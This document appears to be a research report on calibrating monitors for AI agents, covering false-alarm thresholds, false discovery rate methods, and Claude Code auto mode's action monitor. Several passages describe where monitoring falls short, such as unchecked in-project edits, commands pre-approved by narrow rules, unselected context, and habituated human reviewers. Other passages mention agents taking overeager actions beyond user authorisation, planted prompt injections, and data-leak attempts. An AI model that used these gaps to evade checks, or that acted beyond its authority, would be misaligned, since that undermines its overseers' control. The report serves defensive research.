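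Gao argues that developers should decide what counts as one alarm and lock the threshold before they look at any test results, because both choices can change the error rates a great deal. In one of Gao's tests, which used AgentDojo, monitors predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool output it read. Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, as if a system might retry a task. A false alarm was a flag on any attempt in which the agent ignored the instruction.

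In a later check, Gao varied the number of attempts per unit and recalibrated each time for a 5% false alarm limit. A monitor that used only visible text caught 36% of the harmful units with one attempt each, but 5% with ten. The samples were small, with 14 harmful units at one attempt and 38 at ten. Even so, a developer who chose the unit after seeing these figures could report a much higher detection rate.

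Locking the threshold also exposed a mismatch between the calibration tasks and the test tasks. Gao had 100 benign calibration units, enough to certify a false alarm rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. On the test tasks, though, the main probe flagged 14 of 75 benign units, or 18.7%, and two other monitors flagged 20%. If the calibration and test units had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Adjusting the threshold on the test set would have hidden this failure.

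A version of the probe that averaged activations ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 harmful units at the 5% limit.

In another test, on a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 benign calibration units. A 5% limit needs 59 and a 10% limit needs 29, so the monitor had no valid threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a 0% false alarm rate, which would have been technically accurate but very misleading.

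Zero false alarms during calibration can be just as misleading. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, studied monitors that use several statistics to check for signs of damage during a model's training. In a simulation with 12 independent statistics, Wang set each threshold to give no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data, the individual false alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and the chance that at least one statistic raised a false alarm was 98.5%.

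This is close to what theory predicts. If the threshold is the higher of two calibration maxima, a new series exceeds it a third of the time on average. With 12 independent statistics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (2/3)¹², or 99%.

Wang found the same problem in real training runs. Wang calibrated on two healthy runs and tested on a third, rotating through all three, and got a false alarm every time. Five statistics were each tested for both rises and falls, so a total false alarm limit of 5% left 0.5% for each of the ten tests. Two calibration runs are too few to estimate a rate that low, because the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

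An agent monitor that combines several detectors can use one threshold instead of splitting its false alarm allowance among them. The developer converts the detectors' scores to a common scale, takes the highest score from any detector in each benign run, and calibrates the threshold on those maxima. Limiting false alarms to 1% of benign runs with 95% confidence still takes 299 benign runs, however many detectors there are.

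## When many runs are monitored, which error rate should be controlled?

The thresholds in the previous section limit how often a monitor flags a benign run. A company that runs many agents also needs to know what share of its alarms are false. Suppose its monitor checks 100,000 runs a day, 10 of which contain a violation. If the monitor has a 1% trajectory false alarm rate and catches 80% of violations, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and 8 true ones on an average day, so under 1% of its alarms are real.

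Bayes' theorem gives the general relationship. If a share π of runs contain a violation, the monitor catches a share d of them, and its trajectory false alarm rate is a, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

When violations are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate a than on the detection rate d. Catching all 10 violations would raise that share only from 0.8% to 1.0%. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.008%. Longer runs lower the share further. If every run had ten times as many chunks at the same threshold, independent mistakes would produce about 9,600 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

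Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention. Axelsson based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

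### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of flags that are false, counting the fraction as zero when nothing is flagged. In the fleet above it is about 99%. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed it as a less strict target than the family-wise error rate. One of the paper's examples was screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads do little harm but too many would burden follow-up testing.

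Their procedure starts from p-values. A run's p-value is the probability that a benign run would score at least as high. To hold the false discovery rate to q across m runs:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with the limit i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is within its limit, and flag that run and every run with a smaller p-value.

Here are ten invented runs with q = 10%, so the limits rise in steps of 0.01.

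| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7–10 | 0.38 to 0.91 | 0.07 to 0.10 | No | No |

The procedure flags the third run even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fourth and fifth runs' p-values are within theirs. The Bonferroni correction at 10% would flag only the first two runs.

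To see why this works, suppose we flag every run with a p-value of at most t. We expect at most m × t false flags, so if r runs are flagged, m × t/r is a cautious estimate of the share that are false. At t = 0.048 the estimate is 10 × 0.048/5, or 9.6%. The procedure picks the cutoff that flags the most runs while keeping this estimate no higher than q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q when the p-values are independent.

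They also applied it to a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The trial's published claim of lower mortality was based on a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni's correction at 5% supported only three findings, all with smaller p-values. The new procedure supported those three and the fall in mortality.

### How many benign runs the p-values require

A developer can calculate p-values from n benign calibration runs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied the standard formula:

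p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

As with whole-run thresholds, the score can be the run's highest chunk score, and the calibration runs should be of similar length.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which limits what the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag. With 999 calibration runs, it is 0.001. In a fleet of 100,000 runs with q = 10%, the p-value at rank i can be at most i in a million, so at least 1,000 runs would have to tie at 0.001 before the procedure flagged any of them. About 100 benign runs would reach that value by chance, so even with all 10 violations the total would fall far short, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. Flagging just eight runs would require a p-value of 8 in a million, and so at least 124,999 benign calibration runs. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models that classify phishing, notes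 that this kind of calibration also doesn't break ties between coarse scores or improve the ranking.

All the p-values share one calibration set, so they aren't independent. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, provided the benign runs are independent, because the sharing creates only positive dependence. But the same dependence raises the false alarm rate of Fisher's method for combining p-values from a nominal 5% to 20.5% when there are three test cases for every calibration case.

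The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, as does the guarantee of the basic ranking rule for thresholds. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration runs, one of these adjustments raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so the developer would need even more calibration runs.

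More calibration data also doesn't make a monitor better at distinguishing violations from other runs. Suppose run scores are Gaussian and violations raise them by just enough for the monitor to catch 80% of violations at a 1% false alarm rate. In the fleet of 100,000, holding the false discovery rate to 10% would mean catching fewer than one in ten violations. Even if the company let half of its alarms be false, it would catch only about one in six.

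### A benign run gets no benefit

Applying this looser target to the chunks of a single run doesn't help a developer avoid the any-chunk rule's strict thresholds when the run is benign. In a wholly benign run every flag is false, so V = R. The share of false flags is then 1 if the monitor flags anything and 0 if it flags nothing, so its expected value is the probability of at least one flag. The false discovery rate of such a run therefore equals its family-wise error rate, which is the trajectory false alarm rate.

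If a developer applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately to the chunks of each run with q = 10%, up to 10% of benign runs will contain a false flag, which could be 10,000 runs a day in the fleet. To flag only 1% of benign runs, the developer has to set q to 1%, just as with Bonferroni's correction.

Pooling the chunks of all runs into one test causes a different problem, because most flagged runs can be benign even when few flagged chunks are false. Suppose 1,000 runs have 1,000 chunks each. One run is malicious, and 900 of its chunks have p-values close to zero. With q = 10%, the procedure flags about 1,000 chunks, of which about 100 are false, as intended. But those 100 are spread across about 95 benign runs, so about 95 of the 96 flagged runs are benign.

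The malicious run caused this by loosening the threshold for the other runs. Its 900 flags raise the p-value cutoff to 1 in 10,000, whereas a lone suspicious chunk would need a p-value of 1 in 10 million to be flagged. Without the malicious run, the procedure would have a 90% chance of flagging nothing. If the false flags were clumped, they would fall in fewer runs, but the mismatch would remain. If the company acts on runs, it should control the share of false alarms among flagged runs.

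### Runs first, then chunks

A monitor can test at two levels. It first gives each run one p-value and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the runs, so a run with 900 suspicious chunks counts as one discovery. It then tests chunks only inside the flagged runs, to show a reviewer where the problem is.

The chunk tests can't treat the scores as fresh evidence, because the same scores got the run flagged. A simple correction is to shrink the error rate allowed inside each flagged run in proportion to the share of runs flagged. If s of m runs are flagged, the monitor tests the chunks of each one with a family-wise error rate of q × s/m. Each of the m runs then contributes at most a q × s/m chance of a false chunk, and a false chunk in one run counts for 1/s of the average over flagged runs. Multiplying these together gives at most q. (This sketch treats s as fixed, and full proofs need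 conditions on how the runs are selected.)

The correction is severe when violations are rare. If 10 of 100,000 runs are flagged and q is 10%, the allowance inside each flagged run is 0.001%. For a run of 100 chunks, that is 1 in 10 million per chunk. Few developers could calibrate chunk p-values that finely. For human review, it may be enough to list each flagged run's chunks from most to least suspicious, without a guarantee about individual chunks.

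### Streams with no end

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires all the p-values at once, but a live monitor has to decide about each run before it reads the next. A developer could guarantee a limit on the error rate with the spending sequences from the previous section, but the thresholds would keep getting stricter. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that slow this tightening by relaxing the threshold after each discovery.

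Foster and Stine proposed the first, alpha-investing, in 2008. It starts with an error budget and tests each run at a level αₜ, flagging the run if its p-value is at most αₜ. The budget grows by α if the run is flagged and otherwise shrinks by slightly more than αₜ. Each flag increases the denominator of V/R, which leaves room for more false flags later.

LORD spends each reward on a fixed schedule that starts high and declines. It keeps the following estimate at or below α:

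(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ) / max(R, 1)

The numerator is a cautious count of the false flags expected so far, as in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. SAFFRON also estimates how many runs are benign, and runs with small p-values add nothing to its count. This helps only when violations are common. In the review's simulations, SAFFRON detected more real effects than LORD when over 5% of the hypotheses were real effects, but only 0.01% of the fleet's runs contain violations.

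These methods can do very well when there are many effects to find. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 p-values from a study of mouse genes. A spending sequence found 795 genetic effects, LORD found 8,517 and SAFFRON found 14,268. But about a fifth of those p-values were significant before any correction, so discoveries kept replenishing the error budget.

A monitored fleet has long gaps between detected violations. With 10 violations in 100,000 runs, the gap averages 10,000 runs even if the monitor catches every one. Under LORD's usual schedule with a 10% target, the amount that the latest discovery contributes to the test level falls from about 0.04% after 10 runs to about 1 in 3 million after 10,000. A p-value that small requires about 3 million benign calibration runs. Statisticians call this loss of power "alpha-death".

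The opposite problem is "piggybacking". After a wave of real attacks, the budget is large, so the threshold for later runs is lenient. False alarms can then surge even though the rate over the whole stream stays within its limit. The review describes versions that gradually give less weight to old discoveries, and others that pause testing to recover from alpha-death. In a safety monitor, such a pause would leave some runs unchecked.

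### When benign runs resemble each other

The proofs for LORD and SAFFRON originally required independent p-values, but false alarms in real runs often share a cause. If a software update changes a log format, hundreds of benign runs may read the new logs on the same morning and set off the same false alarm.

Methods based on e-values can tolerate this. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 for a benign run, such as the value of an e-process when the run ends. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, introduced e-LOND, which flags run t if its e-value Eₜ is at least 1/αₜ, where

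αₜ = α × γₜ × (number of earlier flags + 1)

and the fixed weights γₜ add up to at most 1.

A flagged benign run adds 1/R to V/R. Its Eₜ × αₜ is at least 1, so this addition is at most Eₜ × αₜ/R. R counts this flag and all earlier ones, so αₜ/R is at most α × γₜ. A benign run's e-value averages at most 1, so each benign run adds at most α × γₜ to the false discovery rate, and all of them together add at most α. This proof holds however the runs are related.

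Xu and Ramdas describe experiments as "doubly sequential", with evidence building up inside each experiment while new experiments keep arriving. Monitored agent runs have the same structure. Many runs overlap, so a monitor that might stop a run midway has to set that run's threshold at the start, before it knows the outcome of other runs still in progress.

e-LOND's weights still shrink over time. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, found that this costs it a lot of power, and proposed e-LORD, which spends a share of whatever budget remains. In exchange, it needs e-values that stay valid given all past decisions.

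| Method | What it controls | What it assumes about benign runs | After a long quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-investing | Expected false flags divided by expected flags | Each p-value is valid given past decisions | Little budget left |
| LORD | False discovery rate | Independent or positively dependent p-values | Strict until the next discovery |
| SAFFRON | False discovery rate | Same as LORD | Much like LORD when violations are rare |
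| e-LOND | False discovery rate | Valid e-values, with any dependence | Weights keep shrinking, though past flags still help |
| e-LORD | False discovery rate | Each e-value is valid given past decisions | Budget shrinks and discoveries never refill it |

### Little use in agent monitoring so far

Few published monitors of language-model agents seem to control the false discovery rate. Gao, like Sadhuka and colleagues, limits false alarms per task or per run. Perhaps the closest example is *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks claims made by AI agents that help run an energy system. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the claims' p-values at each time step. The paper calls the independence assumption an idealization, since all the claims in a step depend on the same physics, so it also checks the error rates empirically.

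The procedure has also been used recently on related problems. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to identify documents that a model probably trained on. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) uses it to look for watermarked text in many streams at once, with a 10% target.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of controlling the false discovery rate when language models search for patterns in another model's behaviour. Without it, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. An e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reduced this to about the 10% target, but also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

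### Blocking, reviewing and counting

If an alarm stops the agent, the trajectory false alarm rate is the better target. Each false alarm harms a particular user, even if most other alarms are correct. A false discovery target would also make that user's risk depend on other people's behaviour. A 10% target, for example, allows about 100 false alarms on a day with 900 true ones, but almost none on a day with few true ones. *ConformalGuard* likewise limits the share of legitimate cases that it blocks. Gao notes that an overall limit doesn't protect the worst-affected group, so a company may want a separate limit for each kind of work.

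The false discovery rate makes more sense when alarms go to human reviewers. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes it as a way to manage limited resources, because it measures the share of reviewers' time spent on false alarms. But a strict target can leave the queue nearly empty when violations are rare. In the Gaussian version of the fleet, a 10% target catches fewer than one violation a day on average. If reviewers instead read the 100 highest-scoring runs each day, they would find about 5 of the 10 violations among 95 benign runs. For a company willing to read 20 transcripts to find one serious violation, a fixed queue is better than a 10% false discovery rate.

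To estimate how common violations are, a company doesn't need a low error rate so much as an accurately known one. If a share f of all runs is flagged, then

π = (f − a) / (d − a)

With 1,008 flags in 100,000 runs, a = 1% and d = 80%, this gives the correct answer of 10 violations. But if the true false alarm rate is 1.1% and the company still believes it is 1%, the estimate becomes about 137. Even if both rates are known exactly, the daily number of false alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 31, which moves the estimate by about 40 violations. Averaging over many days reduces that noise but does not correct an error in a.

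## How can a deployment live with the false alarms that remain?

A false alarm that ends an agent's run can waste hours of work, while one that makes the agent try a different command may waste only seconds. Suppose a monitor falsely blocks a share p of benign actions, and each false block has a probability c of ruining the task. If these events are independent, the chance that false blocks ruin a run of n checked actions is

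1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−npc)

This is the formula for the trajectory false alarm rate with pc in place of p. At the 0.4% rate of Claude Code's action monitor, a run with 1,000 checked actions has a 98% chance of at least one false block. If every false block ruined the task, 98% of such runs would fail. The share would be 18% if one in 20 false blocks ruined the task, and 4% if one in 100 did.

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, reduces all three quantities. A second classification stage lowers p, exempting low-risk actions lowers n, and letting the agent continue after a block lowers c.

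### A second look at flagged actions

In auto mode, the action monitor replaces the prompts for users to approve each command. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, outputs yes or no in a single token. If it flags an action, the same model re-examines it, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

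| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter would be unusable on its own. If its mistakes were independent, a benign session would probably have a false block within eight checked actions. The reasoning stage releases about 95% of the benign actions that the filter flags, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks. It never examines actions the filter has passed, so it can add misses but not correct them.

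The miss rates for overeager actions are uncertain. A 17% miss rate on 52 examples is about nine misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this test set, so its 6.6% miss rate would probably be higher on new cases.

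A second check removes a false positive only if it doesn't repeat the first check's mistake. The filter alone flags 8.5% of benign actions. Suppose the reasoning stage alone would block 5%. If its errors were independent of the filter's, the two stages together would block 8.5% × 5%, or about 0.4%, of benign actions. If it erred only on actions that the filter also got wrong, they would block 5%. Anthropic doesn't report the reasoning stage's error rate on its own, so we can't tell from its figures how independent the two stages are.

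Both stages use the same model and the same prompt, apart from the final instruction, and neither receives tool outputs. The second stage takes little extra computation because the system can reuse most of the work from the first. Its reasoning can correct a hasty judgement, but not an error caused by missing information. For example, if nobody has told the monitor that a storage bucket belongs to the company, an upload to it looks like a leak at both stages.

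Most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred because the monitor misjudged whether the user had consented to an action. It detected the danger of an action, such as a force-push that overwrites shared history, but treated a vague request to "clean up the PR" as permission for it.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe scores each prompt. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. This cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. The middle range can extend below the probe's usual threshold, so Flash can also catch attacks that the probe would have missed.

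The two monitors make different mistakes. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash, but it missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, versus 14% for Flash. Another setting of the cascade did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, presumably by sending Flash at most 2% of prompts. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it's unclear which setting is best.

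These figures are for single prompts. If a similar probe sent 8% of an agent's chunks to a language model, a run of 2,000 chunks would need about 160 calls. The cascade would lower the false positive rate per chunk, but the remaining false positives would still accumulate over the run.

### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason as a tool result, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic writes that a false positive therefore leads to a single retry. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, it pauses and the user has to decide whether to approve the action. Approving it turns auto mode back on.

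In March, runs with no user to ask ended when they reached either limit. Under Anthropic's current documented rules, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. The total carries over throughout the session and resets only when it reaches 20.

Under these limits, the monitor still blocks every action it flags, and the count only determines when a person gets involved. An alarm that needs at least k flags can let a single dangerous action through even if the monitor flags it.

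At 0.4%, the monitor makes about four false blocks per 1,000 benign actions. If they are independent, they reach the limits this often:

| Benign actions checked | Expected false blocks | Chance of 20 in total | Chance of three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | about 1 in 100 million | 0.006% |
| 3,000 | 12 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 53% | 0.03% |

False blocks therefore almost never trigger the limit of 20 in a session with 1,000 checked actions, but they interrupt about half of sessions with 5,000. Counting only the blocks in the latest 1,000 actions would avoid this, since independent false blocks would almost never reach 20 within that window.

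Retries are unlikely to be independent, because the agent is usually still trying to do the same thing. Suppose the monitor falsely blocks 0.4% of fresh actions, plus a share r of the retries that follow a false block. Each initial false block then leads to three blocks in a row with probability r². About 4% of sessions with 1,000 fresh actions reach the three-block limit if r is 10%, and 63% do if r is 50%. At 50%, each initial false block also produces 1.75 blocks on average before the user steps in, so a typical session reaches 20 total blocks after about 2,900 fresh actions instead of 5,000.

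The documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks context about the user's infrastructure. By default, the monitor treats only the working directory and the remote repositories already connected to it as trusted. Anthropic's configuration guide recommends adding the company's source-control organisation and main internal services, which removes the most common false positives. One such entry can prevent many related false blocks without loosening the monitor elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to involve the user after three blocks in a row, because they may know the missing fact.

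Technical failures can block even more actions in a row. In sessions where a server reviews actions, Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict.

### Whether agents recover from blocks

A retry does little harm only if the agent can find another way to finish the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small open models (9 and 20 billion parameters) on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. In two of their three agent designs, the same model also acted as a verifier that checked each action and could send it back for revision. After three rejections in one turn, the agent's last proposal went ahead.

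The rejections weren't independent. Of 2,414 unbroken series of rejections, more than 95% ended after one rejection, so at most about 120 reached a second. But 28 reached a third, so at least 23% of second rejections led to another. In those 28 cases, the verifier gave the same reason all three times. If 28 in 2,414 of auto mode's initial false blocks also led to three in a row, about 4.5% of sessions with 1,000 fresh actions would reach the limit, compared with 0.006% if false blocks were independent.

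Agents that got past the verifier often still failed the task. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of runs with rejections only, and 7.7% of runs with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections, so blocking may not explain the whole difference. If it did explain the whole drop from 21.3% to 18.7%, that would be a relative loss of 12%. With c at 12% per false block, auto mode's error rate would ruin 38% of runs with 1,000 checked actions.

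That is probably too pessimistic for a current coding agent, since these models failed most of the tasks even without a verifier. Sah and colleagues also don't separate false rejections from correct ones, although they note that the verifiers sometimes confused permitted identity checks with actions that change data.

Over longer runs, checking seemed to delay success more than prevent it. On the airline tasks, the larger model had completed 16.0% by turn 5 without a verifier, but 9.3% with one that knew the airline's rules. By turn 15, the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%. The smaller model completed 28.7% of the tasks within 30 turns without a verifier and 25.3% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

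Allowing more turns didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the larger model's limit from 15 to 30 turns increased its success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further improvement. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though some of the extra tokens went to a separate planning step. Thirty turns is short compared with a coding session of several thousand actions.

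### From actions to sessions

Users notice how many of their sessions are interrupted, which depends on how many actions the monitor checks in each one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll and software company, had included a denial since mid-May. If every denial were false and independent, and the monitor's false positive rate were 0.4%, an average of about 26 checked actions per session would produce this figure:

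ln(1 − 0.10) / ln(1 − 0.004) ≈ 26

This calculation illustrates how the rates relate and is not an estimate of Gusto's session length. Some of the denials were presumably correct. If half of the affected sessions contained a false denial, the answer would be 13 actions. If false denials usually came in pairs, it would be about 53. Sessions at Gusto also range from twenty-minute tasks to long unattended ones, and an average doesn't show that variation.

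The 0.4% may not apply to Gusto either. It comes from Anthropic employees' tool calls, and since March Anthropic has changed the default model behind the monitor and added more rules. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that the monitor made sense when it stopped a session, but one person's experience doesn't show how many denials were false. Gusto would have to review a sample of denials and count the checked actions in each session to find out.

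### Checking fewer actions

A deployment can reduce false blocks by exempting some actions from the monitor, as auto mode does for file reads and most in-project edits. Suppose a session has 1,000 benign actions and only 200 reach the monitor. If the monitor falsely blocks 0.4% of the benign actions it checks, the expected number of false blocks falls from 4 to 0.8, and the chance of at least one falls from 98% to 55%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the monitor would rarely block a harmless file read anyway.

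The exemption leaves harmful edits to the project's own code unchecked when the agent makes them. Anthropic justifies this by saying that developers can review these edits through version control, but that works only if somebody reviews them before the code runs. The monitor still checks changes to certain sensitive files, such as shell start-up scripts and Claude Code's own settings.

Users can also write rules that approve particular commands in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as permission to run any shell command, but keeps narrow ones. A command that matches a narrow rule normally runs without a check, even if it contains a harmful argument that the user didn't anticipate. A setting sends almost all shell commands to the monitor, but this adds delay and creates more chances for a false block.

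Auto mode's separate probe still scans what the agent reads for prompt injections. The probe only adds a warning, so a false positive does much less harm than a mistaken block would, and the deployment can tolerate more of them.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check less text for each action. When an agent proposes an action, the system uses a language model's attention weights to find the passages that most influenced it. It takes the three ten-token windows with the most attention, plus the 150 tokens before each and the 50 after. A second model then reads these passages, about 630 tokens in all, and judges whether they contain an injection.

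The number of verdicts therefore depends on how many actions the system checks, not on how much text the agent has read. Splitting 100,000 tokens into 512-token chunks would create 196 chances for a false positive, while AgentWatcher makes one decision. It also selects passages by how much they influence the action, so an odd passage elsewhere in a long context doesn't trigger an alarm just by being the most suspicious one.

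On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to at most 1%, while the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 73% to 71%. On a set of web tasks without attacks, the agent completed 99% both with AgentWatcher and with no defence, but 8% with the detector PIGuard. An agent may finish a task despite a false alarm, so these completion rates don't give a false alarm rate.

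Selecting passages may account for only a small part of this. When the second model read the whole context on AgentDojo, attacks still succeeded at most 1% of the time and the agent completed 70% of its tasks. Selection helped more on some long documents. In a set of coding tasks, it reduced one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%.

AgentWatcher doesn't check text outside the selected passages, so it can overlook an injection that hasn't yet affected the agent. Each check also takes about 8.2 seconds, or nearly 14 minutes for 100 actions. Wang and colleagues suggest checking only high-risk actions and, in long runs, searching only the most recent outside text. Both save time, but leave low-risk actions and older text unchecked.

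### People as the last check

Sending an alarm to a person helps only if the person examines it. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They blocked the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

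Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

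The study also shows that a tired reviewer might add little to the monitor. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and people blocked six of those. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the monitor's. Using both the monitor and human review would raise the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, these testers were handling routine prompts. A user who knows that the monitor has just blocked three actions might look more carefully, but the study didn't test that.

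Independent evidence also suggests that repeated review becomes less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes. Between their early and late reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. Yu compared each reviewer with their own earlier behaviour, so differences between reviewers can't explain the change. But the agents' code may have improved in ways the study didn't capture, and reviewing a finished change is different from approving a command while someone waits.

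Too many prompts can also lead users to turn the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Experience may change how people supervise as well as how much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

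A deployment should therefore limit how many alarms reach a person, as well as how many benign runs it flags, especially when violations are rare and most alarms are false. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. People may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that they still read some requests, and that they give more attention to a few substantial questions than to a long series of small ones.
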